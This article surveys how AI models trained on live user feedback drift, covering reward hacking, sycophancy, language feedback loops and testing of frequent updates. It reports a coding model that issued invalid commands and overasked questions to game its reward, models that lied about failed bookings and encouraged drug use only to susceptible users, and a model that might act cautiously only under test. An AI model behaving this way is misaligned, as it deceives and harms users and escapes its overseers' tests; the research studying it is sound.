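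The first problem involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid command, so invalid commands never received a negative reward, while real attempts at hard tasks often did. Training therefore made real attempts less likely without discouraging invalid commands, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

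The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, but the reward function never penalized asking more of them, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward function to stabilize it.

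Cursor has since used more targeted corrections. One bad command among hundreds barely affects the final reward for a long task. When training *Composer 2.5*, Cursor therefore inserted a hint where the model made the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then trained the model to act at that point as it would have with the hint. This resembles the self-distillation method described earlier, which uses the user's next message as the hint.

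### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it is also harder for the model to get away with it. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and object when it goes wrong. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

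In the A/B test of GPT-4o, users preferred the flattering model and returned to it more often, so its flattery raised the scores that were supposed to reveal it. Users exposed the problem by complaining in public within two days of the full release. Someone at OpenAI then had to read those complaints and decide to give them more weight than the ratings.

Cursor's argument is stronger for code than for conversation, because code is much easier to check than, say, advice about a quarrel. A program either runs or crashes, and a programmer deleting a bad edit an hour later is more reliable feedback than a thumbs up. However, an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in place for years. Even in Cursor's own example of the clarifying questions, it was the company's monitoring that caught the problem.

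### Manipulating the most susceptible users

Before the GPT-4o update, some researchers had warned of worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, the preference-tuning method that Hillel and colleagues later attacked with false ratings. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting.

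In one setting, users could not see that a booking had failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and gave it a thumbs up if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model began encouraging them to do so.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It could earn the highest total reward this way because it kept the approval of the other 98 per cent. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in this model.

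Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, improved scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

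Williams and colleagues used simulated users, who were simpler than real people, and models that are now old. The largest, Gemma 2, had 27 billion parameters. Their result is best read as an early demonstration that targeting is possible, but it does not show how often a current commercial model would learn to do it.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) examines what can happen when susceptible users are harder to recognize. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to comfort simulated users, with the users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied, from none to half, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

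The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts. Before training, the model told 34 per cent of the blamed writers that they were not in the wrong. After training, that figure was 34 to 36 per cent when none of the training users were validation-seekers, and it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share.

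The model had lowered its standard for clearing all writers, but had not become worse at telling the two kinds of post apart. When a quarter of the training users were validation-seekers, the share of writers it cleared among those whom readers had found blameless also rose, from 61 per cent to between 67 and 78 per cent. Asking for honesty did not noticeably help. When writers at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, the share it cleared still rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 for those who made no such request.

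When the researchers revealed users' wishes during training, the model learned to tailor its judgements to those wishes. It cleared at least 96 per cent of the writers who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This reproduces the main result of Williams and colleagues with a newer model and a different training method. It also suggests hiding users' characteristics from a model would not solve the problem, because the model may instead become less honest with everyone.

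Common tests of sycophancy and empathy again showed almost no change. Zhang and colleagues also tested released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models cleared more writers who were at fault than their original versions did, even when the writers asked for honesty. One of the five, Kardia-R1, cleared 64 per cent of these writers, compared with 30 per cent for its original version. These models differ from their originals in several ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the mix of users was responsible.

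Neither study trained a leading commercial model. The available tests of newer chatbots cannot isolate the effect of user ratings, because they measure behaviour after all of the training. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a small, informal test of a recent ChatGPT. The chatbot partly agreed with a claim that social media makes people happier, but in a fresh conversation it began its answer to the opposite claim with "Broadly, yes". Both answers added plenty of qualifications, so the user's view changed the emphasis more than the substance.

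### Echoing each user's norms

The Reddit posts are partly a test of norms, because readers judge the writer by shared expectations about how people should behave. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes a study led by Myra Cheng at Stanford University in which 11 AI models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases where readers had blamed the writer. In one case, a visitor had left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Readers said the visitor should have taken it home, while a model said the visitor had done their best. In another experiment, with 800 people, talking to an affirming chatbot about a real conflict made participants less willing to apologize. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), warns that users' positive feedback can then make the models more sycophantic.

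A model trained on user approval might learn only to agree with whoever is asking, while appearing to learn its users' norms. Suppose one user complains that a guest was rude to bring no gift, and a user from another social group complains that a host was rude to expect one. Each gives a thumbs up to a reply that takes their side. Judging by the ratings, the model has adapted well to both groups, but it has learned nothing about when people in either group expect gifts.

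Learning slang could make this echoing more precise. Vocabulary often suggests a person's age, politics or community, so a model that understands more of it has more clues about what each user wants to hear. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with clear clues would learn to echo each group separately, while one without them would become more permissive towards everyone. No experiment has tested this with slang, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a description of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models.

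A developer cannot simply penalize all agreement, because users should decide some matters themselves, such as how they are addressed. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop training from making sycophancy more common. In the earlier example, the penalty would be 0.2, the extra reward that agreeing earned. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and a dispute about manners may have no answer that everyone accepts as true.

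*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models for users' well-being, warns that rewarding affirmation teaches a model to confuse emotional support with endorsement. When training a model on social norms, a developer could score support and fairness separately. Users could rate whether they felt understood and kindly treated, while people on both sides of the norm rated whether the reply described the disagreement fairly. A reply could then sympathize with the offended host and still mention that many guests don't expect to bring a gift. The host might like that reply less, so the fairness score would need enough weight to offset the lower approval, or a minimum that every reply had to meet.

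## When a model changes the language and opinions it learns from

Training can distort a model's view of its users even when their reactions are honest and the developer weighs them sensibly. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may change how those people talk and think. If the developer then trains on what they write, it can mistake the model's own influence for something people came up with themselves. This feedback loop has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

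1. **People write.** Developers confirm that they train on public text and, in many cases, on conversations with users.
2. **A model learns from them.** It also develops habits of its own, which researchers can measure by comparing its writing with people's.
3. **People absorb the model's habits.** There is good evidence of this for some English words, and much weaker evidence for opinions.
4. **The next model learns from those people.** This must happen to some extent whenever a developer trains on recent text. But the studies described here do not follow a habit all the way round the loop, and predictions about many rounds come from mathematical models and simulations.

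### "Delve" in podcasts

The best evidence for the third step comes from Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. To find words that ChatGPT overused, they first had several GPT models polish texts from before ChatGPT's release, such as scientific abstracts, and compared the results with the originals. "Delve" stood out most. When GPT-3.5 edited an abstract, the odds that it contained the word rose about 380-fold.

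"Delve" soon spread through scientific writing, but a writer can paste in text containing the word without adopting it, so the researchers studied unscripted speech. They sampled 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026 and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. They then used a classifier trained on human ratings to remove episodes that sounded scripted, based on signs such as missing hesitations and self-corrections. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

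A simple before-and-after comparison would not show what caused a change, because "delve" might have become more common anyway. The researchers estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT by constructing a counterfactual, called a synthetic control, from other words:

ŷₜ = Σⱼ wⱼ yⱼₜ, where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Here yⱼₜ is how common word j was in month t, and ŷₜ is the expected figure for "delve". The software drew on 100 words with similar histories and chose their weights, wⱼ, so that the mixture followed the use of "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before ChatGPT. The researchers excluded words that ChatGPT strongly favours or avoids. They also excluded the words closest in meaning to "delve", since people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less.

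The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below the expected share. The first period runs from December 2023 to May 2024, and the second ends in April 2026.

| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

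The rise in science and technology is the best supported of these results, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 63 per cent. None of the 100 comparison words showed as large a rise in the same calculation. The increase in education narrowly missed statistical significance, and use in sports podcasts was 7 per cent lower than expected.

The wider analysis covered 3,535 words, including "delve". Of the 36 that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common than expected without ChatGPT and 8 less common. The increase was clear for 13 of the 28, and the decrease for 2 of the 8. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates. They found almost no change in the trend for these words, so the increases are unlikely to have merely continued an existing trend.

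### Why "delve" fell again

Use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell below its expected level, which suggests that the loop does not simply amplify itself. By then the press and social media were discussing the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's models were using it less. GPT-4o's edits raised the odds of "delve" in an abstract about 40-fold, far less than GPT-3.5's had, and GPT-5's edits made the word rarer than in the original human-written abstracts.

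Podcast data cannot separate these two causes. But if people had only been seeing the word less often, its use would probably have drifted back towards the old level. Instead, it fell below that level, which suggests that some speakers were avoiding the word. Yakura and colleagues think they did so because it had come to sound inauthentic. Other favoured words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", attracted less attention, and their use stayed above the expected level.

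A model trained on podcasts from early 2024 would have learned that "delve" was becoming more common, just as people were starting to find the word embarrassing. People later avoided it, and a model should follow that new social norm. Those who write formal English with a chatbot's help, including many who learned English as a second language, may now be judged for using such words.

### Adopting a word within minutes

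The podcasts show what happened across many speakers, but not whether talking to a chatbot was enough to change anyone's vocabulary, since people could also have picked up "delve" from articles or colleagues. The same researchers tested for direct influence in an experiment with 496 people.

Each participant played 12 rounds of a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot described one of six images, and the participant guessed which it was, then described the correct image aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup", and chose the set of words at random. Participants used the chatbot's word in 61 per cent of cases and the alternative in 17 per cent.

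Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new images with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word more often than the alternative, by 58 to 23 per cent. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 of them said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

The word each person saw was chosen at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the test lasted only one session, and "mug" and "cup" are familiar words that reveal little about the speaker. People may be slower to adopt slang that marks them as young or as members of a group.

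The speed of retraining still matters in online learning. If a chatbot introduces a word in the morning and users repeat it in the afternoon, a system that trains overnight will learn from conversations that seem to show people like the word. Slower retraining at least gives some of the words users borrowed from the chatbot time to fade.

### A smaller study of speech

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) also studied unscripted podcasts but reached a more cautious conclusion. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology shows, with equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after 2022. They counted words that earlier research had linked to AI.

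Of the 20 such words that occurred, 14 became more common. The increases were statistically significant for "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". The other six became less common, significantly so for "realm" and "crucial". As a group, the AI-associated words became significantly more common, while a comparison group of 87 synonyms showed no significant change. Speakers had therefore moved towards the models' vocabulary for some words but not others.

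Use of "delve" rose by 47 per cent, similar to the result from the larger study, but the increase was not statistically significant. Judging from the rates, the word appeared only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times afterwards, too few to rule out chance. The later period also ran into 2025, so it may have included part of the word's decline as well as its rise.

Anderson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the changes. They could not tell how word use would have changed without AI, and many of the words were already spreading before ChatGPT. People may have used "align" more because they were talking more about aligning AI with human values. The synthetic control and the experiment in the larger study remove much of this doubt for words in general, though not for each word.

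The smaller study also discusses preference tuning as a possible source of the words the models overuse. The people who rate answers may prefer a polished style that most users do not. If so, the model learns a small group's taste and spreads it to people who did not share it.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Another concern is that people and a model will make each other more confident of the same mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) sets out a mathematical model of how this could happen. Qiu also led the ProgressGym study of changing morals.

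In the model, a group of users and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each of them makes a new measurement containing some random error. The users also learn the AI's current estimate, and the AI learns theirs. Each combines this information with their own measurements, giving more weight to estimates held with more confidence. Confidence here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. It changes as follows:

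- a user's confidence = confidence from own measurements + λ₂ × the AI's confidence
- the AI's confidence = confidence from own measurements + λ₁ × the users' confidence added together

λ is how much a user trusts the AI's estimate relative to their own. At 1, they give both estimates equal weight, and at 0.1, they give the AI's a tenth as much weight as their own.

The users and the AI all mistakenly treat each other's estimates as independent evidence. Suppose a user tells the AI that a number is probably about 50. The AI takes this into account and says that it also leans towards 50. The user becomes more confident, although the AI's answer was partly based on the user's own opinion. The AI then learns from that extra confidence, and the cycle repeats.

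Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of users and λ₁ and λ₂ are the levels of trust in each direction. With 100 users and trust of 0.09 in both directions, this factor is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, so each trip adds less confidence than the last. Together, the trips can make users about five times too confident, since 1/(1 − 0.81) is about 5.3, but new measurements eventually bring everyone to the right answer.

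If trust is 0.11 in both directions, the result is 1.21, so each echo is stronger than the last. Borrowed confidence grows about 45-fold in 20 round trips and almost 14,000-fold in 50. Confidence from real measurements grows only in proportion to time, so later evidence can no longer correct the early errors, and the group settles on a wrong answer and grows more certain of it. The threshold is exactly 1, which with 100 users means mutual trust of 0.1.

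### How realistic is the threshold?

Taken literally, the formula implies that lock-in is almost unavoidable for a popular chatbot. With 10 million users, mutual trust of about 0.0003 would be enough to cause it. But this assumes that the AI's trust in each user stays the same as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, since a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

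Suppose instead that the AI gives its users' combined evidence the same weight as its own. Then (N − 1)λ₁ is 1 regardless of the number of users, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means users must trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some people may do this on some subjects, but the threshold is much higher than 0.11.

The model also assumes that users never talk to each other and that nobody works out where the AI got its opinion. A real chatbot has other sources, such as old books, web searches and automatic checks of its answers, and users can check facts for themselves. The researchers leave open how much these differences would weaken the loop.

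Another assumption, that the AI tells everyone the same thing, is only roughly true. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton test with 160 American users just before the November midterm elections. Each asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory on and off. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small amount. These preliminary results suggest that ChatGPT still gives most people similar answers.

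Greater personalization would replace one large loop with many small ones. Qiu and colleagues warn that people could still become locked in separately, but by their formula this should be harder. For one user and one AI, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in would require λ₁λ₂ to be above 1. Sycophancy could raise the AI's factor in that product, because a chatbot trained to please may give a user's opinion more weight than any evidence it has.

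The model fits changing language least well, because language has no fixed number to discover. If most people start saying "delve" because a chatbot does, then "delve" is common usage. For words and manners, the harm would be a loss of variety, or influence that nobody chose, rather than an error that better measurements could reveal.

### A simulation and a year of chats

To see how the loop might work with opinions in ordinary language, the same team simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Their opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether a falling population would be good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, and revised their views. They believed the authority was an expert, but it had only read and summarized their own statements.

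Opinions converged on all four topics, and in eight runs they ended near one extreme of the scale. On one topic, the average opinion rose from 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the group's views could not have caused this shift, so the model that played every part was probably adding its own bias. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts. The result shows that such a loop can work, but it is weak evidence of how often real people would behave this way.

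For real behaviour, the researchers turned to WildChat, the public collection of chats that other teams have used to train models on users' reactions. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 people over about a year. The team extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then measured diversity by

D = 1 − log E[ |T| / |T(u, v)| ] / log |T|

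|T| is the size of the whole tree, and |T(u, v)| is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, u and v. E is the average over such pairs. D is close to 1 if most pairs share only the trunk, and 0 if everyone mentions the same concept.

In the main analysis, the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. The loop alone cannot explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. People may have been moving certain tasks from one model to the other, though the researchers doubt that this explains the whole difference. People may also have been discovering new uses for a chatbot, which would make their conversations more varied.

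The team found more consistent results around the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. After each of the three switches it could study, the trend in diversity on the main measure turned downwards. The other measures mostly showed the same change, but one turned upwards after the last switch. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and allowed for other differences, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

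A new version can change conversations for reasons unrelated to the loop. People may ask for different things because it is better at some tasks or refuses more requests. The chats also cannot show that the new versions learned narrower opinions from people influenced by the old ones. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say that companies with their own chatbots could run randomized tests to settle the question.

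### Opinions move less than words

The strength of the loop depends on how much a chatbot changes its users' opinions in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

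Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The smaller figure is more relevant here because the feedback loop depends mainly on influence that nobody asked for. A chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone might have even less effect.

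Large effects also tend to fade. In two of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI initially moved opinions by 12.9 points, but the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments.

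These results make rapid lock-in of political opinions look unlikely, but they do not rule out slower lock-in. A one-point shift could matter if it affected hundreds of millions of people and each new model added to it. The covert chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas models in the loop mostly repeat people's beliefs back to them, which people may resist less.

People may be easier to influence when they have not yet made up their minds. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts evaluated a farm advice programme with help from an AI agent. They had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. Anthropic had secretly made each agent favour one option, chosen by coin toss.

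The analysts picked the option the agent preferred 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who had started with the opposite preference switched in 60 per cent of cases. Yet 52 per cent of the analysts considered the final recommendation mainly their own. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so agents in everyday use may influence people less.

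New norms may be more like these choices than like long-held political views. Few people have a firm opinion on whether a term that appeared last month is offensive. If they ask a chatbot, its answer could help decide what the norm becomes, and the developer would later find that answer confirmed in its users' messages.

### How rare usages disappear

A feedback loop can also form without changing anyone's mind, if a developer trains a model on text that earlier models wrote. This can reduce quality and variety, a problem known as model collapse. Rare usages disappear first, partly by chance. Suppose people use a dialect word once in every million words, and a model that has learned this rate writes a million words of training text for its successor. The chance that the word never appears is about e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The successor would then have no example of the word to learn from, so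 the word would also be missing from the text it writes.

Models may also write rare words less often than people do, because their settings and training favour likely words. Suppose each model uses a rare word 80 per cent as often as the word appears in its training text. If the first model trains on human writing and each later model trains only on its predecessor's writing, the tenth will use the word at about 11 per cent of the human rate.

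Human text limits the decline. If a share h of each training set is human text in which the word keeps its original frequency, and the rest comes from the previous model, the model's use of the word settles at

0.8h / (1 − 0.8(1 − h))

of the human rate. With half human text, this is about 67 per cent, and with a tenth it is about 29 per cent. The word becomes rarer but does not vanish. This is only an illustration, but it shows why researchers had thought that original human language would act as an anchor and partly contain the problem.

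Yakura and colleagues found that people speaking on podcasts had picked up some of the models' vocabulary. Human text from after 2022 is therefore no longer fully independent of models, which may make it a less reliable anchor. They did not find that people had dropped the words ChatGPT avoids, so it is still a prediction that people will lose rare usages. If they did, adding more recent human text would not bring those usages back. A developer would also need older text, even though it lacks the latest slang.

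### Discounting the model's own influence

Qiu and colleagues point out that current training methods generally treat human feedback as if the model had not affected it. Their mathematical model suggests that if the AI could remove its own influence from each user's opinion, confidence would not feed back between the AI and its users, and the group would reach the right answer at any level of trust. In practice, a developer can only estimate that influence.

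The method used on the podcasts could supply an estimate for words, although its inventors do not propose this use. In early 2024, "delve" was 44 per cent more common than expected in science and technology podcasts. A developer training on those transcripts could restore the word's expected frequency by giving each example of it a weight of 1/1.44, or about 0.69.

Two years later, when people used "delve" 15 per cent less than expected, the same rule would weight each example by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and wrongly cancel out their decision to avoid the word. The developer has to discount what users copied from the model but preserve how they reacted against it. The method also needs years of data from before the model's release, so it cannot be used for new words such as "rizz", and it becomes less reliable as people use many different AI models.

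A simpler check is to look in the conversation logs for who used a word first. If the chatbot introduced the word and the user then repeated it, the developer should not count the repetition as independent evidence that people use it. The evidence is better if the user said it first, although they could have learned it in an earlier chat or from another AI. Similarly, a user who calls a term offensive just after the chatbot has said so provides little extra evidence that people find it offensive.

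A randomized comparison would measure the model's influence more directly. When releasing a new version, the developer could keep a random group of users on the old one for several months. If words or opinions that are more common in the new version's output spread only among the people using it, the developer would know roughly how much of the change to discount as the model's own influence. People in the two groups would still talk to each other, so some of the influence would reach users of the old version, and the comparison would understate the new version's effect.

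## Testing, releasing and reversing updates

An update can still be bad even if the developer filters the data, balances the rewards and discounts the model's own influence on users. The developer also needs tests that catch the damage before the update reaches most users, and a way to restore the previous version. Testing and reversing updates are both harder when a model changes every few hours than when it changes twice a year.

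### Why test results expire

Safety testers assume that people will use the same model they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how this assumption fails when a model keeps learning. Its hypothetical example is CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its tests before launch and refuses to write malware. After launch, CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. Some users object to its refusals, saying that they are security professionals who need the code for testing, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns to give way when users object. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. The test report is then accurate only for the original version, which nobody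 uses any more.

Real users put the same kind of pressure on models as users of the imaginary CodeBot. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict users' approval from about 186,000 reactions in WildChat. They first corrected 572 labels, or 0.3 per cent, where a user had objected to a refusal that was right. In test cases where refusing was right, the model ranked the refusal higher 90.4 per cent of the time with these corrections and 28.5 per cent without them. But the corrections also made it less likely to rank a helpful answer higher when the request was harmless, which it did 72.0 per cent of the time instead of 97.0.

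Refusals also drive some users away. Chatbots sometimes refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message after each kind of response. Of 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect. In many products, rewarding a model for keeping people talking would therefore penalize refusals, including correct ones.

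Testing the model constantly would help, but according to the Oxford analysis, the model may also learn from the tests. It could become more cautious when a conversation looks like a test and stay careless in other conversations. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on an AI safety forum, adds that safety training now has the advantage of coming last, but once a deployed model learns from its work, users' conversations come last instead. Testers would also struggle to reproduce the months of memories that a model might build up in use. If copies of a model share memories or weight updates, values that one copy picks up could spread to the others. People can also spread them, and some users have already posted prompts online that recreate a particular chatbot personality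 in other people's chats.

The post also describes benefits. A developer who sees a model misjudge a new situation could correct it quickly, and people could read what the model had learned if its memories were written in plain language. An honest model that remembered its past actions could explain them better. These arguments mostly concern future systems, and according to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model whose weights can drift without limit.

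### Checks before release

The developer **saves a checkpoint** of the version in use and records how it made the next one. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training system that records each release's parent version, training data, settings and test results, and never overwrites a release. The developer can then reverse an update and trace the cause of a fault, but has to detect the fault some other way. Restoring the weights will not fix a problem caused by the system prompt, stored memories or search tools, because a copy of the weights does not include them.

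The new version should handle recent words and norms better than the old one when tested on examples that were not in its training data. *The Frontier Must Grow* requires a statistically significant improvement and counts related questions as one, so ten variations on a question about "rizz" would count once. This test can catch an update that taught the model nothing or taught it a false meaning, but it doesn't cover words that testers haven't collected or groups they haven't asked.

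**Retesting older usage and fixed principles** can reveal catastrophic forgetting and weakened refusals after an update. Even a small fix can make a model worse. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), an automated system added 17 training examples to fix two remaining errors, but accuracy fell from 99.3 to 98.5 per cent, so the system went back to the earlier version.

Testers need to keep older usage separate from fixed principles, such as the highest-level rules in a company's written guidance. The right answers about principles should stay the same across updates, but those about usage may change. A test written in 2000 could mark a model down for avoiding the term "mental retardation", so people have to review the test's old answers as well as the new model.

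An overall score can hide a serious loss. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found evidence that separate tests for each area of risk catch declines that overall scores miss. *RADE* (2026) suggests also counting how often two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. Suppose that in 1,000 test requests, 12 change from a refusal to an answer and 12 change the other way. The refusal rate stays the same, but D is 2.4 per cent, and testers know which 24 cases to read. The measure misses any change within an answer, such as when a model that used to correct a user now flatters them, because both responses count as answering.

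A test can also be too small to detect a change that matters. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured the smallest change that tests of two small models would detect 80 per cent of the time. One test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. At best, it could detect a change of about 3 percentage points. For a 35-question test of harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so a model could start accepting one in ten of the harmful requests it used to refuse and still have a good chance of passing.

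Kaplan also found that testers can miss a large change by leaving a model's reasoning switched on. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on the resources test was only 1.2 points lower than after training on sound advice, a difference that could easily be chance. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A developer whose product sometimes skips reasoning to save money should test it with reasoning on and off.

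### Losses too small to fail a test

**Compare with the originally approved version.** Suppose a developer allows each update to score up to 1 point below the version before it, and every update loses 0.3 points. With a new version every five hours, as at Cursor, the results would be:

| Update | Time since approval | Loss against previous version | Loss against approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
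| 1 | 5 hours | 0.3 (pass) | 0.3 (pass) |
| 3 | 15 hours | 0.3 (pass) | 0.9 (pass) |
| 4 | 20 hours | 0.3 (pass) | 1.2 (fail) |
| 30 | 150 hours | 0.3 (pass) | 9.0 (fail) |

Each of the 30 updates passes when compared with the version before it, yet the model loses 9 points in about six days. Comparing each update with the approved version instead stops the decline at the fourth update.

Larger losses have built up over successive updates in experiments. *SafeAnchor* (2026) adapted an older Llama model to three specialist fields in turn. With one method meant to preserve safety, the model's safety score fell 24 points in three similar steps, from 91.4 to 84.1, then 76.2, then 67.4.

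Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it with diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They scored the software on the share of sick people it detected and the share of healthy people it cleared, and allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved. Each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next version did the reverse, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, the software became significantly worse on both measures.

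A rule that compares each update only with the first version can let later improvements be lost. If the rule allows a small drop, a model that starts at 80 and rises to 90 can fall to 79 and still pass. In a simulation where versions improved and then fluctuated, this rule performed about as badly as approving everything. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. Their rules also limit how often a bad version passes by luck, which matters when there are many updates. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad updates, the chance that at least one of 30 bad updates passes is 79 per cent.

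These simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees do not hold when the data shifts, as it always does for a model that follows changing language. The strict comparison therefore suits fixed principles better than vocabulary. The Oxford analysis proposes a similar limit, called a drift bound, under which a model must repeat the full tests if it moves too far from the version that testers examined.

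The limit also has to be large enough to measure. Kaplan estimates that detecting a change half as big takes four times as many questions. His best test, which has 30 questions, would need about 300 to reliably detect a 1-point loss and about 3,400 to detect a loss of 0.3. With only 30, it would not reliably detect the loss in the table's model until the eleventh update, more than two days after approval.

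### Trying the update on a few users

**Releasing to a small group.** For risky uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests first running the new version alongside existing work and recording its answers without acting on them. The developer can then give it to a few users, after deciding which results would end the trial. For changes to a model's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a trial on 5 to 10 per cent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. A product updated every five hours would go through about five to ten more updates in that time, so its developer must either update less often or monitor each version for less time.

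Trying an update on a small group of real users exposes it to slang, accents and situations that testers did not think of, and limits how many people a fault can reach. But a trial can easily miss rare harm. Suppose the new version gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, and the trial covers 50,000 conversations. The trial then has a 61 per cent chance of containing no cases. After a full release, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily.

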